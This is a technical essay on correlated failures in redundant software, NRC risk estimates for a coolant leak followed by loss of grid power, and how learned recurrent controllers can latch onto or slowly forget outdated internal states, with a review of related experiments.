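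Eckhardt and Lee published a model in 1985 that makes the difference precise. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a team writes a program that fails on demand *x*. This is the difficulty of the demand. Two teams that never communicate fail independently on any particular demand, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all demands gives:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

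The squared mean is what independence predicts. The variance is zero only if every demand is equally difficult.

Suppose that a program has a 10% chance of failing on each of the most difficult 1% of demands and never fails on the others. It then fails on one demand in a thousand (10⁻³). If two separately developed programs of this kind failed independently, both would fail on one demand in a million (10⁻⁶). The correct figure is 0.01 × 0.1², or 10⁻⁴, because a demand that makes one program fail must be a difficult one, and the other program then has a 10% chance of failing too. Two copies of the same program would fail together with probability 10⁻³. Separate development therefore makes joint failures ten times rarer in this example, while an engineer who assumed independence would expect them to be a thousand times rarer.

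Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use deliberately different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulties:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

If both methods have trouble with the same 1% of demands, the probability that both programs fail is 10⁻⁴, as before. If their difficult demands don't overlap, the programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. Choosing methods with different weaknesses can therefore matter more than keeping the teams apart, but designers seldom know in advance where those weaknesses are.

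### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a version of the same program without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already run on several million.

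The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the versions failed independently. In two cases, eight versions failed. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

The published counts also give a rough estimate of how much a second version would have reduced failures. An average version failed on about 700 cases in a million, and two versions picked at random failed together on about 13. A two-version system that needed only one correct version would therefore have failed about 54 times less often than a single program. That is a large gain, but if the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been about 1,900. These figures count a case as a failure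 if any of 241 results was wrong, and only one of those results was the launch decision, so they don't give the rate of wrong launches.

Programs that share a mistake don't necessarily fail at the same time. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. One of the affected programs failed 231 times because of this and another only 37 times, but whenever the second failed, so did the first. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. This error affected more than one of their programs in only eight cases.

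Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. The original paper already answers several likely objections. Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses, but the most experienced real-time programmer also made several mistakes that appeared in other versions. All the shared faults the researchers had analysed involved programmers from both universities, so having the same teachers can't explain them. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults and concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked wouldn't have made much difference.

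The small size of the programs is a harder objection to answer. The longest was about a thousand lines, and Knight and Leveson accepted that their result applied only to duplicating small parts of a larger system. They replied that few projects could afford to duplicate more than the most critical parts. They claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures implies, not that it is useless.

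A bigger experiment could measure the dependence more precisely, but Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability that critical systems need. To be 95% confident that two programs fail together on fewer than one demand in a billion, a tester would need to run about three billion demands without a joint failure.

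For a long time, cost was the main obstacle to writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people now generate many versions from one specification. Lower cost doesn't remove the variance from Eckhardt and Lee's formula, and versions from the same model may well have trouble with the same demands.

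### The first estimate for Surry

For *Issue 171*, the loss of grid power shortly after a coolant leak has started safety injection, the NRC first estimated the added risk of core damage by multiplying three numbers. For the Surry plant, with the most pessimistic inputs:

$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 1.6\times10^{-2} = 2.4\times10^{-3}\ \text{per reactor-year}$$

The 0.3 is an upper limit on the chance that the leak leads to a loss of grid power. The analysts based it on a review of 41 power losses that began within the plant's own electrical system, 15 of which became total. That review measured how often an electrical failure spreads, not how often a leak causes one.

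The 0.5 is the chance that the diesel generator connects to pump motors that are still spinning and badly out of phase with it. The analysts assumed that a difference of more than 90 electrical degrees would cause damage, and half of all random connections exceed that.

The last number is the sum of the yearly frequencies of four sizes of leak. Very small leaks contribute 1.3 × 10⁻² per year, more than four-fifths of the total.

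The calculation then assumed that the damage would disable all emergency cooling in both trains and that nobody could restore it in time. The estimate used out-of-step connection to represent the worst case, so it didn't model lock-up separately.

The analysts tried values from 0.3 down to 0.001 for the loss of grid power, which lowered Surry's result from 2.4 × 10⁻³ to 8 × 10⁻⁶. When they applied the calculation to all 108 American reactors for the rest of their licensed lives, the highest value implied about ten core-damage accidents and the lowest about 0.03. The issue's priority therefore depended heavily on a number that nobody had measured.

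### Why the estimate fell

In 1997, Martinez-Guridi, Samanta and colleagues redid the analysis for the NRC in *Evaluation of LOCA With Delayed Loop and Loop With Delayed LOCA* (LOCA is a loss-of-coolant accident and LOOP is a loss of off-site power). Most of the reduction came from better estimates of how often the two events happen together.

The researchers had no suitable leaks to count, so they used reactor trips and safety injections, which strain a plant's power supply in a similar way. From 1984 to 1993, pressurised-water reactors had 1,804 automatic trips, seven of which led to a loss of power, and 100 relevant injections, one of which did. Adding the two rates gives an estimated probability of 0.014 that a leak would lead to a loss of power, with confidence limits from 0.003 to 0.055. The NRC was right to treat the events as linked, because this estimate is about 70 times the chance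 of an unrelated power loss on the same day, but it is only about one-twentieth of 0.3.

They also left out very small leaks, because operators would have more than three hours to restore cooling. That lowers the leak frequency from 1.6 × 10⁻² to 2.5 × 10⁻³ per year. Putting just these two changes into the original formula gives:

$$0.014 \times 0.5 \times 2.5\times10^{-3} \approx 1.8\times10^{-5}$$

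The estimate has already fallen by a factor of more than 100 without any new information about sequencers.

The study then replaced the assumption of total, permanent damage with separate estimates for each way the equipment could fail. It expected no damage to the diesels from an out-of-step connection and put the chance of damage to a pump motor at 0.27. The risk depended mainly on how a plant connects its equipment after the leak and whether it disconnects that equipment when the grid fails. These are some of the results for a pressurised-water reactor:

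| Loading after the leak | Response when the grid fails | Core damage per reactor-year | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| In steps | Disconnects equipment, then reconnects it in suitable steps | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | Lock-up of sequencers or breakers |
| In steps | Disconnects equipment, then reconnects it in steps too large for the diesel | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Diesel overload |
| All at once | Disconnects equipment, then reconnects it in suitable steps | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Breaker lock-out |
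| All at once | Leaves equipment connected, with no delay before the diesel takes over | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | Diesel overload or motor damage |

The NRC closed the issue because the risk was "far less than originally anticipated". That is accurate for the highest early figures, since even the worst row is one-twentieth of Surry's 2.4 × 10⁻³. But Martinez-Guridi and colleagues describe their results for pressurised-water reactors as slightly lower than, or comparable to, some earlier estimates. An NRC re-evaluation in October 1995 had already reached a range of 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The worst row is also about twice the total risk that an earlier study calculated for accidents starting inside the Sequoyah plant, and the researchers warned that the sequence could dominate the risk at some plants.

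The study did not evaluate individual plants or establish which plants belonged in which row. This weakens the case for closing the issue without new requirements. None of the 20 plant risk assessments it reviewed modelled the problem properly, and nine contained little or nothing about the protective features involved.

Operators might not know which row applies to their plant. NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-91* (1985) describes the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, where sequencers were meant to connect safety equipment to the diesel generators in steps. The sequencers were supposed to be bypassed while grid power was available, but the logic checked for grid power upstream of the safety buses. After a fire, the plant was using one transformer for safety equipment and another for everything else. If the safety transformer had failed during an accident, the logic would still have detected grid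 power through the other one and bypassed the sequencers. All the safety equipment would have connected at once, probably stopping both diesels. A design review after the fire missed the error, and the plant's training staff found it in August 1985.

### A lock-up probability based on judgement

Martinez-Guridi and colleagues found no data on how often a sequencer locks up when the grid fails partway through its steps. They used expert judgement to set the probability at 0.1, and at 0.5 for the second train once the first had locked up. They needed similar judgements for most of the other shared failures:

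| Failure in the first train | Chance that the second train fails too | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relay breaks | 0.06 | Failure data |
| Sequencer locks up | 0.5 | Judgement |
| Pump breaker locks out, loading in steps | 0.5 | Judgement |
| Pump breaker locks out, loading all at once | 1 | Judgement |
| Diesel overloads | 1 | Judgement |

The data-based value is close to the 5% in the worked example. The others are far higher because both trains have the same design and go through the same sequence of events. With β at 0.5, the second channel in that example would only halve the unavailability.

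Separate design teams might not have helped much either. American plants had to handle a leak and a power loss that happened together. In that event, no equipment would already be running on grid power when the power failed, so a designer working to that requirement had no particular reason to disconnect any. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, a delayed power loss is a difficult demand for every team that starts from the same requirement.

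Operators would have little time to correct a lock-up. The study estimated that they would need 25 minutes to reach a sequencer, reset it and connect the remaining equipment. After a medium-sized leak, the core would begin to uncover in about 16 minutes, so the study assumed that operators would not recover in time after medium or large leaks. For small leaks, which leave about three hours, it put the chance of failing to recover at 5%. The 25-minute estimate is plausible given that operators at Vogtle took 19 minutes to get the diesel running the first time.

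Treating lock-up as a matter of chance may itself be wrong. The researchers note that a given sequencer design will either lock up in this situation or not, so they also tried probabilities of 0 and 1. For the lowest-risk row in the first table, the estimate became 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ with a probability of 0 and 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ with a probability of 1. Suppose that a tenth of such plants always lock up and the rest never do. The average probability is still 0.1, but the average risk is:

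$$0.1 \times 3.6\times10^{-5} + 0.9 \times 1.5\times10^{-6} \approx 5\times10^{-6}$$

This is almost twice the study's figure of 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, because in a plant that always locks up, both trains lock up together. Variance has the same effect in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but there it is between demands rather than plants. No plant has the average risk, and the risks of the two kinds of plant differ by a factor of 24. An engineer could tell which kind a plant is by tracing its logic diagrams, or by giving a spare sequencer an accident signal and cutting the power a few seconds later.

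## How a learned controller can hold an outdated internal state

A neural network could contain a latch that nobody designed, because it has no logic diagram for an engineer to trace, only a large table of numbers that training has adjusted. A few simple equations show that such a latch is possible, but not that one has occurred in a working plant.

### Controllers with and without memory

The simplest learned controller is memoryless. It computes its action *a* from the current measurements *x* and nothing else:

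$$a_t = \pi(x_t)$$

This controller can act on outdated information only if its inputs are outdated, for example when a data link keeps delivering the last good value. It responds to fresh readings as soon as they arrive.

A controller without memory has only its current readings to act on, and these often don't reveal enough. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of a robot trained to imitate an expert who waits for ten time steps and then moves on. The readings don't change during the wait, so the robot can't tell how long it has been waiting, and both waiting and moving on look correct. It may wait far too long, which would look like a lock-up even though no stored state is involved. Memory also helps a controller through gaps in its measurements. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026), an air-hockey controller saved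 96% of shots despite a 400-millisecond gap in its tracking of the puck, but only 50% when the researchers erased its memory at the start of the gap.

A windowed controller receives the last *W* sets of measurements:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t, x_{t-1}, \ldots, x_{t-W+1})$$

A false reading can mislead a controller that uses only the last *W* steps of data until the reading drops out of that window. *W* is hard to choose. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) considers a robot arm whose friction depends on earlier movements, whose effect decays over a characteristic time τ. If the window is as long as τ, a movement made just before it still has about 37% of its effect on the arm, and the controller has no record of that movement. A window three times as long reduces this to 5%, but keeps a false reading in use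 three times as long.

An input can sometimes affect the controller for longer than the limit of *W* steps. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested a network with a window of 40 steps in each of three layers. Because information can pass from one layer to the next, an input could in principle still have an effect 117 steps later. The limit disappears if the window includes the controller's own past actions. The controller could then keep repeating an action because it took the same action on the previous step, long after the input that first prompted it has left the window.

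A recurrent controller carries a hidden state *h* from step to step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t)$$

An old measurement changes the hidden state, which affects the next hidden state, and so on, with no fixed time at which its influence ends. Whether that influence fades depends on the function *f*, which training determines.

### A latch that nobody drew on a diagram

Consider a hidden state with only one number:

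$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + u_t)$$

The input *u* is a weighted combination of the current measurements, and the tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The 2 is the recurrent weight, which sets how strongly the old value affects the new one.

With no input, the unit can rest at about +0.96 or −0.96. Zero is also a solution of the equation, but it is unstable, so any small disturbance moves the unit towards one of the other two values. If the unit is at the low value, a sustained input above about 0.53 moves it to the high value, where it stays after the input ends. It returns only after a sustained input below about −0.53. The unit behaves like a seal-in relay, with a strong positive input as the start button and a strong negative input as the stop button.

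Whether an input switches the unit depends on its strength and duration. An input of 0.5 never switches the unit, however long it lasts. It raises the value to about −0.80, and the unit drops back when the input ends. An input of 0.6 must last at least 12 steps to switch the unit, and if it ends sooner, the unit drops back. An input of 1 must last at least three steps.

Suppose that training has produced a controller with an internal unit whose high value represents a grid failure and makes the controller hold back the large pumps. The unit's input is 1 when the voltage is low and 0 when it is normal. A brief grid failure switches the unit to its high value. When the voltage recovers, the input returns to 0, but the unit stays high because the controller has not learned to reset it. The controller therefore keeps holding back the pumps, even though all the sensor readings are correct.

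The threshold follows from the recurrent weight *w*. The unit leaves its low value when the input is just large enough to make that resting point disappear. At that moment the two sides of the equation, drawn as curves, touch without crossing, which requires *w*(1 − *h*²) = 1. Solving for the input gives:

$$u^* = \sqrt{w(w-1)} - \operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{w}}$$

| Recurrent weight | Resting values with no input | Sustained input needed to switch |
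|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 only | No latch |
| 1.01 | ±0.17 | 0.0007 |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 | 0.21 |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 0.53 |
| 3 | ±0.995 | 1.30 |

The row for 1.01 agrees with an example in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020). With random inputs of up to 0.0006, that unit kept two separate stable responses, and its starting value decided which one it followed. With inputs of up to 0.01, the starting value no longer mattered, but the unit wandered between the areas around its two old resting points. A unit with a weight this close to 1 barely works as a latch, since small amounts of noise can set or clear it.

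Some designers want a controller to hold its state. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, built a network from units that each have two stable states, modelled on nerve cells that can hold information for an arbitrarily long time. The network did much better on tasks that required very long memory. A latch works well when the controller must remember a single early event, and training may well produce one even if the designer didn't build it in.

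### Forgetting slowly

A controller can also act on old information for a long time without having a latch. *State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory* (2023) describes networks whose hidden state follows a linear rule. With a single number and a retention factor λ, the rule and its solution are:

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + b x_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad h_t = \lambda^t h_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-i}\, b\, x_i$$

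Each step multiplies the old contribution by λ. If λ is 0.999, the time for a memory to halve is:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.999} \approx 693\ \text{steps}$$

Reducing it to 1% takes about 4,600 steps. How serious that is depends on how often the controller runs. A robot controller running at ten steps a second would need nearly eight minutes, and a building controller running once a minute would need more than three days. Both would eventually recover if left alone, but the two-state unit would not. If a controller is still misbehaving after an hour, an operator couldn't tell from that alone which of the two mechanisms was responsible.

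Many recurrent networks vary the retention factor from step to step by means of a *gate*, a number *z* between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its inputs and, in some designs, its hidden state. In the widely used gated recurrent unit, or GRU, the update has this form, where *h̃* is a candidate for the new value:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde h_t$$

A gate near 1 replaces the old value, and a gate of 0.001 gives a retention factor of 0.999. If the gate opens during a disturbance and almost closes in calm conditions, the network holds the value it stored during the disturbance for as long as the calm lasts. A designer who checked only how quickly the network updates in an emergency would miss this.

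### Why training may not teach a reset

Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its results over many practice runs, called episodes. The controller learns to clear its memory of a fault only if some episodes reward doing so, and an episode that ends during the fault provides no such reward.

Suppose episodes last 500 steps and a 400-step fault begins at a random step in each one. An episode includes the recovery only if the fault begins in the first 100 steps, so four episodes in five end before the fault does. The remaining episodes have, on average, only 50 steps after the fault in which a stale memory could harm the controller's performance. If faults last 500 steps or more, no episode includes a recovery.

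Training on short episodes also limits the range of hidden states the network learns to handle. With λ = 0.999 and a steady input that adds 1 at each step, the slow memory reaches 394 by the end of a 500-step episode but approaches 1,000 if the input continues. A controller running at ten steps a second takes about 26 million steps in a month, which is more than enough to approach that limit. The rest of the network would then have to act on values about two and a half times as large as any in training.

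Most training programs also set the hidden state to zero at the start of each episode. This erases whatever the network stored in the previous episode, so the network never has to do so itself. Experiments by Wang and colleagues show why that might matter. Their agents repeatedly searched a dark room for a key and then a door, and had to remember where both were. In training, each task lasted 500 steps with one room layout, and the agents always started a new layout with their memory cleared. The researchers then ran the trained agents for 4,000 steps without clearing their memory.

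When the layout stayed the same for all 4,000 steps, a GRU agent opened about 41 doors in the last 500 steps, more than in the first 500. When the layout changed every 500 steps, it averaged 1.6 doors in each later layout. The length of the run alone can't explain the drop, because the agent did well over the same number of steps when nothing changed. An agent that could remember at most the last 32 steps averaged 1.9, so the GRU's memory was of little or no use after a change. We can't tell from the scores whether the GRU was still holding the old layout or had lost it and failed to store the new one. An agent with a memory designed by the researchers averaged 9.4, but even it recovered in only about a third of the new layouts.

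The usual training method has particular trouble correcting a latch. It works out how much each past hidden state contributed to a later error by multiplying derivatives, one for each step in between. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, citing earlier work by Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, identifies this product as the source of the difficulty in learning long-term connections. For the two-state unit at rest, each derivative is:

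$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} = 2(1 - 0.9575^2) \approx 0.17$$

Over ten steps the product is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the controller makes a mistake because the unit is in the wrong state, almost no training signal reaches whatever put it there ten steps earlier. The flatness that weakens the signal also makes the latch resistant to noise, so a reliable latch is hard to correct.

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) examines a related problem in recurrent language models, which also carry a hidden state as they work through a text. Several of these models performed worse once a text ran longer than those in training. In one model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), the spread of the numbers in the hidden state nearly doubled by position 8,192. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu argue that training on short texts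 leaves the model unprepared for hidden states that arise only later.

Researchers measured the influence of old text by comparing the model's prediction from the whole text with its prediction from only the recent part. The failing models depended far too much on the very beginning. One remedy was to start each training text with the hidden state left over from a different text. This took 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, and allowed models trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens to handle texts of 128,000.

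That remedy trains the model to make good predictions despite a stale state, in this case a hidden state left over from another text. Engineers could train a controller in the same way, by starting some episodes with memory from an earlier fault. The result may not carry over directly, because a controller's actions change its later inputs, while a language model's predictions don't change the fixed text it reads.

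There is better evidence that agents can learn to replace a memory when the task requires it. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* that most memory tests reward an agent for keeping one cue until the episode ends. They built a maze with a series of corridors, each with a new sign that made the previous one obsolete. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network with a trainable gate for forgetting, completed 98% to 100% of the mazes with corridors of varying length. Three other memory designs completed 6% or less when there were five or more corridors. But every design, including the LSTM, failed completely at the much harder task of tracking several coloured cubes that moved about, where the agent had to decide which parts of its memory were still true.

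Clearing a controller's memory on a fixed schedule can make it perform worse. In *DRAM* (2026), a robot controller succeeded in 99% of tasks when its memory was reset only between episodes, but in roughly 73% to 76% when it was reset every 8, 32 or 128 frames. A version without this memory succeeded in 96%. The network with memory had learned to depend on its being continuous, so resetting it mid-task disrupted control.

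### Windup and outdated estimates in conventional control

Engineers dealt with stale numerical memory long before they used neural networks. Many industrial controllers contain an *integrator*, which keeps a running total of the error *e*, the difference between the target and the measurement:

$$I_k = I_{k-1} + K e_k \Delta$$

A running total of past errors lets the controller remove small persistent errors, because the total keeps growing until the controller corrects them. *Integrator windup* occurs when the total keeps growing after the equipment has reached its limit.

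For example, suppose a tank's heater is controlled only by its integrator, with *I* as a percentage of full power and *K* equal to 0.05% per degree per second. The heater loses its electricity supply for ten minutes, during which the tank is on average 10 degrees too cold. The total grows by 0.05 × 10 × 600, or 300 percentage points, from 40% to 340%, although the heater can deliver at most 100%. After the supply returns and the tank reaches its target temperature, the controller keeps the heater at full power until the tank has been too hot for long enough to remove 240 points from the total. At an average of 5 degrees too hot, that takes 16 minutes.

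The well-known remedy is for the controller to stop adding to the total while the heater is at its limit. This works because the engineer knows which number is the integrator, what it means and when the controller should stop adding to it.

A learned memory can grow in much the same way. Wang and colleagues tested a version of their agent that added each new summary of events to the old one instead of replacing it. In a maze task of 500 steps, this version reached 76% of its goals, compared with 80% for the standard version. After 4,000 steps in the same maze, it reached only 5 goals in every 500 steps, compared with about 27. The numbers in its memory had drifted steadily in one direction and become tens of times larger than the standard version's, a problem an engineer could not have foreseen from the 500-step result.

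Outdated estimates are another familiar problem. A conventional controller often estimates a quantity that it can't measure directly, or can measure only with noise. In the simplest case, it corrects the old estimate by a fraction *L* of the difference between the new measurement *y* and that estimate:

$$\hat x_k = \hat x_{k-1} + L\,(y_k - \hat x_{k-1})$$

Each step removes a share *L* of any error in the old estimate and leaves 1 − *L*. With *L* at 0.2, less than 1% of the error remains after 21 steps. With *L* at 0.001, each step leaves 99.9% of the error, so it takes 693 steps to halve.

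A Kalman filter, the standard method for such estimates, calculates *L* from the assumed noise and the assumed rate of change. If the engineer sets the assumed rate of change to zero and provides no starting estimate, the filter averages the measurements, and *L* is 1/*n* at the *n*th one. If the quantity changes after 1,000 measurements, the estimate takes another 1,000 to get halfway to the new value. The usual correction is to set the assumed rate of change above zero, which keeps *L* from becoming too small.

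In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) construct a recurrent controller for a linear system with random noise and a quadratic cost. The controller's hidden state is exactly the Kalman estimate multiplied by a fixed matrix. But training may not produce such a hidden state. In their experiments, most networks trained only to maximise reward didn't develop the structure that the theory describes, and the theory doesn't cover GRUs or LSTMs.

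Latching, slow forgetting and runaway totals are therefore not new, but in a learned controller nobody decides which number in the hidden state does which job. An engineer who clamps an integrator knows its name and unit of measurement, whereas the state that holds back the pumps may be spread over hundreds of numbers that also do other things. Its threshold results from training and may change when someone retrains the network. Nobody has written down a reset condition for it, although researchers can sometimes extract a small finite-state model that approximates one.

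### When new readings overwrite the old state

In many networks, new readings correct whatever the controller remembers, a property called *fading memory*. *State-space fading memory* (2026) proves that a system with bounded inputs has this property if it meets a stability condition called incremental input-to-state stability. Roughly, this condition requires two copies of the controller that start with different memories and receive the same inputs to end up in the same state.

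Ceni and colleagues prove that either of two conditions is enough for the old state to disappear in a common type of recurrent network. One is weak recurrence. In the one-number example, a weight *w* below 1 shrinks the difference between any two starting values at every step:

$$|h_t - h'_t| \le w\,|h_{t-1} - h'_{t-1}|$$

With *w* at 0.9, less than 1% of the difference remains after 44 steps, whatever the inputs are. The same decay prevents the network from retaining useful information for 1,000 steps.

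The other condition is large inputs that reach every unit. A strong enough input pushes each unit to the flat end of its tanh curve, where the old value hardly matters. Inputs can fail to meet this condition without being obviously small. In another of the paper's examples, one unit has a weight of 1.5 and receives inputs that switch between +0.15 and −0.15. The size of these inputs is below the threshold of 0.21 given by the formula above, and the network provably keeps two stable responses for every such sequence of inputs.

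*Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems* (2025) claims more generally that memory fades for "generic inputs" whatever the design of the network. "Generic" means typical in a mathematical sense, and a plant that runs steadily for months may not supply typical inputs. Ceni and colleagues also show that a very slight change to a sequence of inputs can leave only one stable response. Under their measure, however, a slight change can include large differences in the distant past or future, whereas an engineer needs the old state to disappear within minutes.

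For a controller with a latch like the two-state unit's, new readings will clear an outdated state if all of these are true:

- The readings after recovery push the unit in the opposite direction, instead of merely returning to zero.
- The push is above the threshold and lasts for enough steps.
- It reaches every part of the hidden state that affects the action.
- The controller's own actions don't prevent those readings from occurring.

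The pump example does not meet the first condition. If training had made normal voltage produce an input of −0.6, the unit would clear itself 12 steps after the voltage recovered.

The last condition is easy to overlook because it depends on the plant as much as on the network. Suppose a controller closes a valve after detecting what looks like a leak, and only a normal flow reading would clear its memory of the leak. With the valve closed there is no flow, so that reading never arrives, even if the pipe is sound. As with the self-test inhibit at Turkey Point, the stored state blocks the action that would clear it. Someone would have to open the valve by hand for the controller to receive a normal reading.

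## Experiments on learned controllers with bad inputs and memory

The result that the pump controller stays latched after a grid failure comes from a calculation. Researchers can test whether trained controllers behave this way by changing their memory, breaking their equipment or altering their inputs, and measuring what they do. The closest experiments use simulated tasks such as searching a room, driving or flying. In several of them, the controller kept acting on information that was no longer true.

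### Giving an agent the wrong memory

Wang and colleagues directly tested the effect of a wrong memory. Their dark-room agent keeps a short summary of earlier events and rewrites it every 32 steps. They took a summary the agent had written in one room and put it into its memory in another. On its next attempt, the agent tended to go first to where the key had been in the original room. Only the memory had changed, so it must have caused the detour.

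A memory can also go out of date without anyone altering it. When the room layout kept changing, an agent that kept a record of every past step opened an average of 0.8 doors in each later layout, even fewer than the 1.9 opened by the agent limited to the last 32 steps. In an unchanged room, the full-record agent still opened 28 doors in the last 500 of 4,000 steps.

The evidence from the maze task is weaker. By the end of a long run, the full-record agent had almost stopped reaching goals even in an unchanged maze, so its failure after the maze changed may have little to do with outdated memory.

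The corridor mazes that Shchendrigin and colleagues built help to separate keeping a memory from replacing it. An agent in a maze with one corridor only has to remember one sign. With three corridors, it has to replace the old sign twice. These are the success rates for three memory designs with corridors of up to ten steps:

| Corridors | LSTM | Fast and Forgetful Memory | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
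| One, random length | 100% | 100% | 57% |
| Three, all the same length | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Three, random lengths | 98% | 0% | 16% |

In Fast and Forgetful Memory, old information fades at set rates. This design could remember a sign, and it could replace it with a new one when signs came at regular intervals, but it failed completely when the intervals varied. This is a concern for protection systems because grid failures and pipe breaks happen at irregular times. The transformer's low scores are weak evidence about replacement because it had trouble remembering even one sign.

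The LSTM scored zero on the harder task with moving cubes, but it scored only 52% on the easiest version, which had a single cube and required no replacement. The task itself therefore probably caused some of its failure.

### Thrusters that fail without telling the controller

A controller with memory might detect broken equipment from the way the plant responds. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026) tested this in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, using a simulated floating robot with eight thrusters and a reaction wheel. The robot had to reach a point up to 3 metres away and stay within 5 centimetres of it for 50 steps. Up to four thrusters lost power, stopped working or stuck open, and the controller received no fault signal.

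During training, a second network called the *critic* predicts how well each run will go. Training then encourages actions that do better than predicted. With *G* for the actual result and *V* for the prediction, the score for an action is roughly:

$$A = G - V$$

Suppose a run normally earns 100 points with working thrusters and 20 with four failed ones, and the two kinds of run are equally common. A critic that receives no information about the faults may predict 60 for both. If the controller earns 30 points with failed thrusters, its score is 30 − 60, or −30, even though it did better than usual for such a run. A critic that receives the fault information predicts 20, so the score is +10. Without that information, the critic's errors tend to cancel out over many runs, but they add a lot of noise.

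Castan and Olivarez-Mendez gave the fault information to the critic during training but never to the controller. With four failed thrusters, the success rates were:

| Controller | Critic | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Uninformed | 4.8% |
| Recurrent, four versions | Uninformed | 1.9% to 4.0% |
| No memory | Informed | 66.4% |
| Recurrent, best version | Informed | 70.2% |
| Recurrent, with fault information in service | Informed | 82.4% |

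Memory alone didn't help. Even with the informed critic, memory added less than four percentage points, so most of the improvement came from learning actions that work under many different faults.

The paper is inconsistent about the 4.8% baseline, describing its training as free of failures in one place and as including them in another. If that controller trained without failures, its poor result isn't surprising, and part of the rise to 66.4% came from training with them. The comparison between recurrent controllers avoids this problem because all of them trained with failures. In that comparison, the informed critic raised the success rate of the same small network from 4.0% to 70.2%.

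In another test, the thrusters failed at step 100 of 400. The recurrent controller's success rate fell to 64.7% and the memoryless one's to 61.0%, so both lost about five points. A version that received the last 32 readings lost 15 points. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez suggest that its window needed time to fill with readings from after the failure. But the window had filled by step 132, with 268 steps left. Unless the outdated readings threw the robot badly off course in those 32 steps, something else probably contributed.

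The study tests adaptation to faults, not stale memory. A failed thruster stayed failed until the end of the run, so a controller was right to remember the fault. Testing for staleness would require repairing the thrusters partway through a run and checking whether the controller kept compensating for the fault.

### A collapsed controller that still looks normal

In the robot-arm study by Cirrincione and Fagiolini, the network doesn't move the arm itself. It adjusts the gains of a conventional controller, which set how strongly the controller corrects an error. In a common form, with *e* for the position error and *ė* for its rate of change, the correcting torque is:

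$$\tau_{\text{corr}} = K\,(\dot e + \Lambda e)$$

Engineers normally choose the gains *K* and Λ once. Here, an attention network, which learns how much weight to give each item in a list, sets them from a short window of recent motion. This should let the controller respond differently when the arm carries a heavier load. The baseline, a controller with fixed gains, had a typical tracking error of 0.132 radians, or about 7.6 degrees.

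When the effects of past movements on friction decayed over 1 or 2 seconds, the network cut the error by more than half on average. When they decayed over 5 seconds, five of ten training runs cut the error by 51% to 65% and two by about 35%. Two diverged during training and ended with errors 15% and 23% larger than the fixed-gain controller's. One collapsed and ended with an error only 6.5% smaller.

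The paper counts four failures in ten runs of the single-layer transformer, but these individual results include only three. They cover all ten runs and match the reported average, so three is probably right. A two-layer transformer failed in one of ten runs. If the two designs were equally reliable, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 29% of the time, or about 15% of the time using the paper's count of four. The data therefore don't establish that the single-layer transformer is more likely to fail.

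An operator who checked only the average error would see nothing wrong with the collapsed run. The network's gains no longer responded to the load, so it applied one compromise setting to every load, much as an engineer might choose by hand. Training had still pushed that setting towards values that work reasonably well on average, so the arm followed its path about as accurately as with the old controller.

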